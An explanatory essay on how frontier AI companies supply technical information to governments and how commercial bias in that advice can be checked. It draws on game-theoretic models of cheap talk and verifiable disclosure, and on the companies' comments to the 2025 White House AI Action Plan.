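# Frontier AI developers as technical advisers to government: commercial bias and how it is checked

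## What governments ask AI developers and why they depend on the answers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments that want to regulate these models, buy them or control their export get much of their technical information from the companies themselves, which answer consultations (formal invitations to comment on a planned policy), testify before legislatures and brief officials in private. The companies gain or lose from the resulting decisions, so the information they provide is commercially motivated testimony. Officials have reason to check it, because the motive alone does not show whether it is true, selective or false.

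An official deciding whether to tighten export controls on AI chips, or whether a new safety rule would let a foreign rival catch up, needs to know how far behind the best foreign model is. Part of the answer is public because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and test them. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI, in its *Data Insights*, placed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models. GLM-5.3 was then the top open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking and other cyber skills.

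But that comparison covers only models that outside testers can reach. Suppose American developers have models *u* months ahead of those, and Chinese developers have models *v* months ahead of what they have published. The real lag is then six to seven months, plus *u*, minus *v*. The official doesn't know either number, though American companies know *u* and Chinese companies know *v*. So she asks the American companies, which have a stake in how she uses their answer.

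### What only the developer can see

Unreleased models are the clearest example of this dependence. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing a large jump in capability, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. The public had little information about the model beyond the company's own test report. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task an AI model can complete, was able to test it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Mythos Preview could manage at least 16 hours of work, near the top of what METR's existing tasks could measure.

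Internal test results are just as hard for outsiders to see. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. Outsiders learned of the acceleration only when OpenAI chose to tell them, and they cannot rerun the test because its text comes from OpenAI's own codebase. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that publishing the results gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

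A developer that runs a model on its own service can also see from its logs what users ask, how often they try to get around the safeguards, and whether some accounts are collecting answers to train a rival model, a practice called distillation. Hardly anyone else has this information. With an open-weight model, the records are spread among everyone who runs it, so no one has all of them.

Outsiders' mistakes about training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, have recently come to light. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

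One of those estimates shows where the error can creep in. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, had guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Claude Opus 4 series. The day after Kaplan's post, in a reply under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he reworked the guess. A common rule of thumb multiplies six operations by the model's active parameters (those it uses on each fragment of text, or token) and by the number of tokens in its training data. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each:

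6 × (650 billion) × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶

His new guess was 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7.3 × 10²⁵, a quarter of his earlier figure. The parameter count enters the formula twice, so overestimating it by 44 percent doubles the result, and the change in tokens per parameter accounts for the other doubling. He had estimated the model's size from the profit margins on serving it and from how fully the company was using its chips, which he also had to guess. The new figure is still a guess. Kaplan's "most" leaves unclear which models fell below the threshold, and Nesov pointed out that the largest ones could have used more.

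Professional estimators acknowledge the same difficulty. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that its figures for developers' compute are more tentative than Epoch AI's usual work. One problem, described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), is that developers rent much of their capacity, so a list of chip owners does not show who uses the chips. The December correction also followed an earlier one in March 2025, when Anthropic told a commentator, whose note Willison (2025) reproduced, that its Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

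Kaplan is himself an interested party. A low figure makes his company's engineering look good, and nobody outside the company can audit it. But disclosing it also had a downside for the company. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that his colleague Sam McCandlish acknowledged this and said developers usually keep such numbers secret for competitive reasons.

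The correction matters to the official making the export decision. If a frontier model takes less compute than she thought, a rival with fewer chips may be closer to building one. But Anthropic attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and a rival without those would not benefit from the lower compute requirement. Whether the rival is closer depends, again, on facts inside companies.

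Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) traces governments' loss of in-house expertise to the public-management reforms of the 1980s and 1990s, when many rich countries contracted out their technology hoping to save money. It argues that large technology firms have since gradually taken on the role of "impartial experts".

### How the information reaches government

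Written consultations are the most open channel. American agencies usually post the comments they receive, so anyone, including a rival company or a university, can read a developer's claim and dispute it. But a company that files on the day of the deadline leaves no time for a reply, and the public version omits trade secrets.

In a legislative hearing, legislators can press a developer's witness, other witnesses can contradict the testimony immediately, and everyone can watch. When Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, he shared the panel with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the industry. People the committee did not invite can respond only in writing.

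In a closed briefing, only the officials in the room hear a developer's claim. There is often no transcript, and a competitor who knows the claim is wrong never learns that anyone made it. Advisory boards allow more scrutiny. The AI safety board that the US Department of Homeland Security set up in 2024 included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, but also academics and civil-rights advocates who could object during meetings. Outsiders have to rely on whatever minutes such a board publishes.

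Testing agreements let government bodies such as CAISI in the United States and the UK AISI examine a model directly. The results go to the testers and the developer, and the public sees what they decide to release.

Developers cannot choose to stay silent when the law requires them to report. An American executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, passed later that year, used the same threshold. It required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which anyone could then criticise, and to report serious incidents confidentially to the state's emergency office. A reporting duty with such a threshold is awkward because the developer is the one who knows whether it has crossed it.

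AI developers tend to give governments their most detailed information in confidence, where outsiders cannot challenge it. They will disclose trade secrets only where competitors cannot read them, but competitors are often the people best able to spot a mistake.

### Error, bias, omission and lying

A statement can mislead an official in several ways, and the remedies differ. An honest error is a mistake that the speaker's interest did not cause, so over many statements, some errors should favor that interest and others should go against it. In sincere bias, the speaker believes what she says, but her interest has affected which evidence she looked for or how hard she questioned it, so her mistakes tend to favor that interest. Selective disclosure means making true statements while leaving out those that would hurt the speaker's case. Lying means saying something the speaker knows is false.

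The argument over pretraining loss shows how much a true figure can leave out. Pachocki had proposed loss as a shared measure for the industry. Kaplan answered with OpenAI's own data, which Faisal (2026) summarises in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad index of capability. An official given only the losses would have accurate figures and would conclude that little had changed from GPT-4o to o3. OpenAI did not withhold its data in this way. It published the numbers where a rival could use them against its proposal, which would not have been possible in a closed briefing.

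Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's earlier advice on compute thresholds was an honest mistake or was shaped by its own interests. When it backed SB 53, the company called 10²⁶ operations a starting point for regulation. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ instead, and that McCandlish now says the higher threshold can miss capable models. Anthropic may have expected to cross the higher threshold more often than it did, having told the commentator in March 2025 that future models would be "much bigger". In that case, its old position was an honest forecast that proved wrong. Or it may have had less reason to question a threshold that most of its models would stay under. Only its internal records could show which explanation is right. McCandlish says the lower threshold may burden Anthropic more than most other developers, which counts in the company's favour, but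 he has not seen the other developers' training data and is relying on a belief that Anthropic trains more efficiently.

Officials can hear a slanted sample of views even when every adviser is honest, because a company can choose whom to put forward. A former congressional staffer interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that firms can support people who already sincerely agree with them, "rather than paying them to change their view".

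### Regulatory capture and information capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry causes a lasting shift in its regulator, from serving the public to serving the industry. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies it to AI and adds that agencies without their own expertise must turn to the firms they regulate for guidance. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture need not involve corruption. Both works use the danger of capture to argue against new AI regulation or a central regulator. The same danger can also support the opposite case, since an industry may equally capture a government and get it to pass weak rules or none.

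Wei and colleagues set a stricter test for capture. The policy outcome must be against the public interest, and industry influence must have produced it. Persuading an official to adopt a good policy therefore does not count as capture, nor does a bad policy that industry did not influence.

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner named the informational side of the problem in "Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture" (2010). *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments, still cites the article. Wagner argued that because American agencies must consider the material participants file, and the law sets no limit on how much they may file, participants have a reason to overwhelm the agency with technical detail. Groups that cannot afford to keep up drop out, leaving the agency with the best-funded insiders. Wagner was concerned with too much information, but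 with frontier AI an agency may depend on a company because nobody else has the facts. Information capture here means control over a regulator's decisions gained through the volume, complexity or exclusivity of the information supplied to it.

### What policy experts reported in 2024

Wei and colleagues tried to find out how the AI industry was influencing policy in the United States. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with policy experts: two with congressional staffers (one current, one former), five with academics and researchers, six with people from American civil society, and four with people from think tanks in the EU and Britain. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

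| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and computing power that shape research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding important facts, releasing helpful ones | 9 |
| Status | Deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
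| Media capture | Sponsored content, shared events, personal ties | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Money, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending more than officials can assess | 1 |

Five further channels, among them the movement of staff between government and industry, came up in three to six interviews each.

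Nine experts worried about companies withholding facts or choosing which to release, and only one worried about companies producing too much paper, the problem Wagner had described. Their examples of withholding included the contents of training data and how little OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-4 compared with earlier models. Several described a subtler advantage in arguments over technical detail. The former staffer said that companies "prefer to have fights in the technical weeds", where they have more statistics than the officials and can produce new ones at will. On agenda-setting, one interviewee raised the foreign-competition argument, which holds that a policy should favour domestic firms because foreign rivals are close behind or ahead. The interviewee said companies were regularly telling policymakers to avoid regulating general-purpose AI so that the United States could win a race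 with China.

Interviews are useful here because much of the influence happens in private and leaves no record to count. They can show which practices well-placed people noticed and how those people thought the practices worked. But the numbers in the table count interviews, so 15 for agenda-setting against 9 for information management does not show that agenda-setting is more common or more effective. Showing people a list also prompts them to find examples for it. The sample was not random, and the researchers approached nobody then employed by a developer of general-purpose models, so the companies' own account of their conduct is missing. Despite their worries, most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had been captured. The interviews took place before the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, and they did not test whether developers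 had told the government anything untrue.

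## Why an interested expert's advice loses information

When an official has to rely on advice from a company that wants her to reach a particular answer, how much she can learn depends mostly on whether she can check the company's claims and on whom else she can ask. Economists have modeled this problem since the early 1980s, usually with stockbrokers, salesmen or lobbyists in mind.

### Claims that nobody can check

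Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an expert who knows something a decision maker does not, and whose words cost nothing and prove nothing. Game theorists call this cheap talk. Suppose a foreign rival's true strength, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only a domestic firm knows it. A regulator must choose a level of support for the domestic industry, *a*, and she would like it to equal θ. The firm would like θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Each side loses the square of its distance from the level it wants:

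regulator's loss = (*a* − θ)²

firm's loss = (*a* − θ − *b*)²

In his lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2007), Sobel uses this version as his leading example.

Suppose *b* is 0.1 and both sides know it. If the regulator believed the firm's report, a firm that knew the rival's strength was 0.5 would report 0.6. If she subtracted 0.1 from every report, the firm would report 0.7. A bigger correction wouldn't help, because the firm would adjust to that too.

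Vaguer statements can still be credible. Suppose the firm says only "weak" when θ is below 0.3 and "strong" when it is above. If the regulator hears "weak", she chooses 0.15, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.3. If she hears "strong", she chooses 0.65. A firm that knows θ is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either choice, so it doesn't care which word it uses. Below 0.3 it prefers to say "weak", and above 0.3 it prefers "strong", so it has no reason to lie. If the split were at 0.5, the firm would sometimes have a reason to lie. The regulator would choose 0.25 or 0.75, and a firm that knew θ was 0.45 would say "strong" because it would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75.

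When the regulator knows only that θ lies in an interval of width *w*, her expected squared error is *w*²/12. She hears "weak" three times in ten and "strong" seven times in ten, so her expected loss is

0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 ≈ 0.031

Without advice, she would choose 0.5 and expect to lose 1/12, or about 0.083. The firm's two words cut that expected loss by more than half.

With a smaller bias the firm can use more than two messages. The firm must be indifferent at each boundary, and this makes every interval wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest interval has width *w*, then *N* intervals fill the range from 0 to 1 when *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1. Since *w* has to be greater than zero, the number of messages must satisfy

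2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

For *b* = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 with two messages and 1.2 with three, so the firm can use at most two. At *b* = 0.25, the left side is already 1 with two messages, so the firm can convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of their model (where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone) divides the range into intervals like these. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof and replaced it in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, but the theorem still holds.

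The firm is more informative when it speaks against its own interest, because the intervals widen towards the top. "Weak" narrows θ to a range of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for "strong". The firm can convey at most two distinct messages. There is also always an equilibrium in which the regulator ignores the firm and the firm, knowing this, says nothing meaningful.

### The credulous regulator and the sceptical one

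The regulator in this example is sceptical. She knows the firm's bias and allows for it, so her choices are right on average, but they are coarse because she learns less than the firm knows. A credulous regulator takes the firm's number at face value. The firm asks for θ + 0.1 and she grants it, so she gives 0.1 too much every time.

In this model, the credulous regulator's expected loss is *b*², or 0.01, which is smaller than the sceptic's 0.031. A firm that knows it will get what it asks for has a reason to ask precisely, so her decisions follow θ closely, with a constant error. The table gives both losses for other values of *b*.

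| Firm's bias *b* | Most messages it can use | Sceptic's expected loss | Loss from granting every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.025 | 4 | 0.0083 | 0.0006 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.25 | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.3 | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

Once the bias passes about 0.29, granting every request is worse than ignoring the firm. A regulator can do slightly better by setting a ceiling. The best rule she could commit to in advance lets the firm choose any level of support up to 1 − *b* (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course). With a bias of 0.1, the ceiling is 0.9 and her expected loss falls to about 0.0087.

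The comparison shows that a regulator loses detail by being sceptical of a firm's advice, but it gives her little reason to believe companies. She can safely defer to a firm only if she knows its bias is small, and a firm with a large bias has every reason to present it as small. Squared error also treats an overpayment like any other mistake, while a public body may object more to consistently overpaying one industry than to errors that cancel out.

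The loss of information hurts the firm too. Its expected loss in the two-message equilibrium is the regulator's 0.031 plus *b*², or about 0.041. If it could commit to reporting θ exactly, and the regulator believed it, its loss would be only 0.01. So a firm with a modest bias would benefit from being able to prove its claims, even though it would then never get the extra 0.1 it wants.

*The Economics of Advice* (2011) applies the same uniform and quadratic assumptions to financial advisers who are unsure how sophisticated their clients are. Developers also advise readers with varying expertise, since the same written comment may reach both a specialist at a testing institute and a legislator's assistant who has an afternoon to read it.

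### When silence gives bad news away

A government can check some of a developer's claims if the developer hands over a test report or lets a government body rerun the test. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theories of direct communication into cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. In verifiable disclosure, a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses the case where claims can be verified, using a salesman and a buyer, and gives a regulated firm and its regulator as another example. Suppose a developer has tested a model's safety and got a result between 0 (terrible) and 1 (excellent), with all values equally likely. The developer wants the regulator to think well of the model. It can show her the result or withhold it, but it can't forge one.

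Suppose the developer plans to hide any result below 0.5. The regulator knows this, so she assumes a silent developer's result is 0.25 on average. A developer with a result of 0.4 is then better off showing it. But if developers show everything above 0.25, the regulator lowers her estimate for the silent ones to 0.125, and those with results between 0.125 and 0.25 have a reason to show theirs too. This continues until developers hide only the worst possible result, which the regulator can then infer from their silence.

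Milgrom's own proof is shorter. Since the developer can always show its result, it never has to accept an estimate below the truth. If the regulator reasons correctly, her estimates are right on average. Since none of them is too low, none can be too high either, so every estimate equals the truth. Milgrom called her attitude "extreme skepticism", and a regulator who has it doesn't need a second adviser.

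He also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst he has seen. A regulator could read benchmark scores in the same way. If a developer ran twenty comparable tests and reported three, she should assume the other seventeen scores were no higher than the lowest of the three. She can infer this only if she knows how many tests the developer ran.

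The argument depends mostly on that knowledge. Milgrom pointed out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and left the case where the buyer can't for others to study. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a single interested party may be enough to bring out all the relevant information if the decision maker reasons strategically and is well informed about both the relevant variables and what that party wants. If she isn't, competition between several parties is not generally enough, although strongly opposed interests can help.

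Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts when a rival could not exploit it. One explanation is that shareholders can't tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who doesn't have one. The same doubt protects a developer that withholds a safety test result. Suppose the regulator knows only that there is an even chance the developer ran the test, and a developer without a result cannot prove that it has none.

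Let *t* be the result below which a developer stays silent. Silence now has two possible sources. Half of all developers never ran the test, and the regulator's best guess for their models is 0.5. Another *t*/2 ran it and are hiding a result that averages *t*/2. Her estimate on meeting silence is the weighted average:

(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5*t* × *t*/2) / (0.5 + 0.5*t*) = (1 + *t*²) / (2(1 + *t*))

A developer whose result is exactly *t* must do equally well with either course, so this estimate must equal *t*. That gives *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, so *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

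So the developer withholds every result below 0.41, and the unravelling stops there. If the true result is 0.2, the regulator's estimate is more than twice that. She makes this error even though she knows that about 29 percent of silent developers are hiding a result, because she doesn't know which ones. She also underrates the models of developers who never ran the test, putting them at 0.41 when 0.5 would be fair.

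The same arithmetic applies to selective disclosure. A developer that wants a Chinese rival's model to look strong compares it with its own, publishes the comparison if the rival does well, and otherwise says nothing.

The more likely the regulator thinks it is that a test took place, the less the developer can hide. If she puts the chance at 90 percent, the cutoff falls to 0.24, and at 99 percent to 0.09. If she learns for certain that the test happened, from a former employee or a contractor's invoice, she can treat silence as the worst possible news, as in Milgrom's model.

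Developers also decide whether to run a test. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, changed Crawford and Sobel's model so that the expert must acquire her information, usually at a cost, and gave lobbyists studying regulation as an example. An expert who would hide a finding has little reason to look for it. A company that chose not to test for a problem can therefore truthfully tell a hearing that it has no evidence of one. Neither a penalty for lying nor a duty to hand over existing results would cover this case.

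### Asking more than one firm

A government could try to remedy this by asking several companies. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) modeled a decision maker who hears from two experts, both of whom know θ exactly and speak publicly, one after the other. They found that whether the experts' biases point the same way matters more than the number of experts.

In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, one expert wants 1/40 too much support and the other wants 1/9 too much. The less biased expert, consulted alone, can convey four levels of θ and leaves the regulator with an expected loss of 0.0083. The more biased one alone leaves her with 0.0332. If neither expert knew about the other, she could combine their reports and reduce the loss very slightly, to 0.0081. But when each knows that the other is speaking, the best equilibrium in which both messages matter has a loss of 0.0247,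 about three times the loss from consulting the less biased expert alone. The regulator should therefore listen to that expert and ignore the other. Krishna and Morgan compared this result to Gresham's law ("Bad advice drives out good advice") and proved it more generally for equilibria in which a stronger rival never leads to less support.

A regulator can try to use one firm to check the other by always believing the lower of their two claims. This can work if the firms speak at the same moment, as companies filing on the same deadline roughly do, because if both tell the truth, neither can raise the level of support by itself. If they speak in turn, the first can add a little to the true figure, confident that the second, which also wants more support, will match it without the two conspiring. Krishna and Morgan warn, though, that full honesty in the simultaneous case breaks down as soon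 as the experts observe θ with even a small error.

The outcome is very different when two advisers have opposed biases. Suppose a developer wants 0.1 too much support, and an opponent who wants too little speaks first. In a dispute over export controls, the opponent might be a chip maker that wants to sell to China. The regulator accepts the opponent's figure unless the developer asks for at least 0.2 more, in which case she accepts the developer's.

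Suppose θ is 0.5. If the opponent truthfully says 0.5, the developer, who wants 0.6, can accept that or object and get 0.7. Both are 0.1 away from what it wants, so it gains nothing by objecting. If the opponent says 0.45 instead, the developer can object and get 0.65, which it much prefers. The opponent wanted less than 0.5 and ends up with more, so it is better off telling the truth.

The threat works for any θ below 0.8. Above that, the developer's objection would have to exceed 1, which no belief about the rival could justify, so the regulator learns only that θ is between 0.8 and 1. Her expected loss is 0.2³/12, or about 0.0007, compared with 0.031 from the developer alone. This loss depends on the size of the developer's bias but not the opponent's. Even when the developer's bias is 0.3, too large for it to convey anything by itself, adding the opponent cuts the regulator's loss from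 0.083 to 0.018.

Two experts together convey no information if both have biases of 0.5 or more. Krishna and Morgan illustrate this with the American television debate *Crossfire*. An extremist can still be useful if the more moderate expert speaks last. In the published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), they added that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

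### Domestic rivals with a common foreign competitor

In these models, whether agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is strong evidence depends on the question an official asks. The firms compete for the same customers, which gives them reasons to contradict each other, so she might give their agreement about Chinese AI a lot of weight. But each firm's bias can be split into a part it shares with other domestic firms and a part that comes from competing with them.

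How well the same two firms check each other can change from one consultation to the next. Suppose the shared part of their bias is 0.15 on the question of how strong the foreign rival is, because all domestic firms gain if the government takes the threat seriously. If one firm would also gain 0.1 more than average from the policy under discussion and the other 0.1 less, their biases are 0.25 and 0.05. Both then want more support than the evidence justifies, even if they compete fiercely, and the regulator can do no better than listen to the second firm alone, with an expected loss of 0.016. On a question where the shared part is zero, such as which of two safety tests the government should adopt, their biases are +0.1 and −0.1. Because these biases are opposed, the regulator can reduce her expected loss to 0.0007.

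A regulator who decides several things at once can learn more from biased experts. Wolitzky describes a result by Marco Battaglini for decisions with two or more dimensions. If two experts' biases point in different directions, even if they overlap, the regulator can ask each expert only about the combination of facts in which that expert has no stake, then combine the answers. Two developers that both want protection from foreign competition but disagree about mandatory testing might, in principle, together reveal everything. Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi found that this can fail when the range of possible facts is limited, because one expert's report then restricts what the other can plausibly claim.

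Even a firm that always wants more can sometimes give a credible ranking. Wolitzky gives an example from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, in which a seller has two products and cares only about making a sale. The seller has no reason to lie about which product is better, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when the buyer hears the answer. A developer might similarly be honest about which of two foreign laboratories is stronger while exaggerating the strength of both. But this works only if the developer does not care which laboratory the regulator worries about, and Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria survive small changes in what the seller wants.

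Theorists have not agreed that opposed advisers are best in every setting. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that a decision maker who hands over the decision itself prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones, and that a second expert can help her even if that expert is as biased as the first or more so. Regulators rarely delegate openly, but an agency comes close when it adopts an industry standard as its rule.

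### Where real consultations depart from the models

The regulator in these models knows the firm's bias. A real regulator has to guess it, and if she guesses too high, she loses useful information. If she assumes a bias of 0.25, she ignores everything the firm says and has an expected loss of 0.083. If the firm's bias is actually 0.025, its advice could have reduced that loss to 0.0083. She would ignore an accurate warning about a foreign rival along with the exaggerated ones.

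Real experts are also imperfectly informed, since American developers can't see Chinese companies' unreleased models. Krishna and Morgan acknowledge that when experts know different things, a decision maker may want to consult several simply to pool their knowledge. Suppose each developer's estimate contains a shared bias of 0.1 and an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A regulator who takes one estimate at face value expects a loss of 0.01 from the bias and 0.01 from the error. Averaging estimates from four developers reduces the expected loss from error to 0.0025, but the loss from bias stays at 0.01 however many she asks.

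In the basic models the expert speaks only once, but legislators at a hearing can ask follow-up questions. This helps, though only slightly in the example with a bias of 0.1. Wolitzky describes a scheme, due to Krishna and Morgan, in which the firm first says whether θ is above 0.2. If it is, a random draw gives the firm a 5/9 chance to say whether θ is also above 0.4. The risk of not getting that second chance keeps the firm honest in the first round. The scheme lowers the regulator's expected loss from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

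Reputation is a more important omission, because developers deal with the same agencies again and again. Suppose a firm with a bias of 0.1 has always told the truth and the regulator believes it. The firm loses 0.01 on each decision, since it always gets 0.1 less than it wants. It could avoid that loss once by lying. If someone exposes the lie, the regulator goes back to hearing only "weak" or "strong", and the firm's loss rises to about 0.041 on every later decision, 0.031 more than before. If exposure is certain, expecting one later decision of equal importance is enough to keep the firm honest. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, it takes four such decisions, and if it is one in a hundred, 33.

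By this reasoning, reputation should restrain false claims about open-weight models, which are likely to be exposed, far more than false claims about what a laboratory has not released. Reputation also restrains a firm less when one decision matters much more than the rest. If a rule on chip exports is worth twenty times as much to the firm as an ordinary decision, even certain exposure deters a lie only if at least seven ordinary decisions follow.

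Experts' concern for their reputations can also make their advice worse. Krishna and Morgan cite work by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen on experts who care only about being proved right by later events. When such experts speak in turn, they may ignore their own information and repeat earlier speakers. Several developers may then give a regulator the same estimate of a Chinese laboratory's progress, even though only the first based it on its own evidence.

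## How a firm's market position shapes what it says about foreign rivals

When American companies agree about a Chinese laboratory, they may all benefit from the same belief. How each company benefits depends on what it sells, and an official can work out most of this before anyone files a comment.

Suppose American developers are six months ahead of China's, and a new safety rule would slow American developers by two months. The rule would use up a third of that lead, but only a twelfth of a two-year lead. A company that dislikes the rule therefore benefits if officials think China is close behind. The same belief helps a company that wants federal law to override state laws, freer use of copyrighted training data, or public help with electricity, because it can describe each obstacle as time lost to China.

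The case for export controls depends on a different belief, that the rival relies on American chips or copies American models. Controls slow a rival that needs what they cut off, but if it can make the same thing at home, they mostly reduce American sales. A rival can be both close behind and dependent, and a developer that favours controls benefits from roughly that picture. A chip seller would prefer officials to believe that the rival is close behind and can manage without American chips.

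| Main business | If officials believe the rival is close | If officials believe it depends on American chips or models |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-model developer (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Gains lighter rules, freer training data, help with power | Gains: controls slow a competitor and leave more chips for American buyers |
| Open-weight developer (Meta in 2025) | Gains the same, plus a reason to spread American open models | Mixed: chip controls slow a competitor, but officials may also restrict models the rival could copy |
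| Chip seller (Nvidia) | Gains a reason to sell abroad before Chinese chips fill the gap | Loses a large market |
| Cloud provider (Amazon, Microsoft) | Gains help with power and permits | Mixed: controls limit its data centres abroad but keep chips available at home |

Google develops closed models, rents out computing power and designs its own chips, so it has interests in several rows at once.

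### What four companies told the White House

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on a planned AI Action Plan. By late April it had published more than 10,000 of them, according to the White House (2025). Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) reports that the office asked in particular how the plan could remove barriers to American leadership. That gave anyone who wanted a rule removed a reason to describe it as such a barrier.

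OpenAI (2025) wrote that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It cited DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had attracted worldwide attention that January, although it judged R1 to be at best level with several American models. It listed four Chinese advantages. Two were the Chinese state's ability to marshal money and energy quickly and its ability to press other countries to adopt Chinese AI. The other two came from American states' AI bills and from copyright rules in democratic countries that limit training data, and OpenAI wanted relief from both.

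It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would protect participating companies from state rules on frontier models, and it counted 781 state AI bills already introduced that year. It also asked for tax credits, loans and guaranteed government purchases to support data centres. It wanted export rules to keep China cut off from advanced chips while letting a larger number of friendly countries buy them without caps.

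Of OpenAI's requests, the one on copyright relied most heavily on China. The company argued that Chinese developers would train on copyrighted work whatever the law said, so if American developers could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". The premise is plausible, but the conclusion also depends on how much worse a model becomes without unlicensed material and how much licences would cost, and OpenAI provided neither figure. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* called the idea of an immediate American defeat absurd. It also disclosed that its writer co-hosted a podcast at the *New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI over copyright, and had a boyfriend who worked at Anthropic.

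Google was more restrained about China. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), it wrote that America led the world but that "our lead is not assured". Like OpenAI, it wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models and wanted to keep training on copyrighted material. Google also cited China when it asked for better access to a procedure for challenging patents granted in error, noting that American patents granted to Chinese holders had grown by over 30 percent in a year. The procedure would help Google just as much against an American patent holder.

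Google and OpenAI disagreed about the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to limit how many advanced chips most countries could buy. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's three tiers of countries but amend them. Google, which sells cloud services, complained that the rule imposed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers".

Meta, which was then giving away its Llama models as open weights, argued that such models were essential for beating China. It warned that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* adds that Meta wanted federal agencies to use open models and the president to declare training on public data fair use. Platformer pointed out that Meta left out researchers' use of Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. This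 is a clear case of selective disclosure, because the omitted fact was the main argument for the controls Meta opposed.

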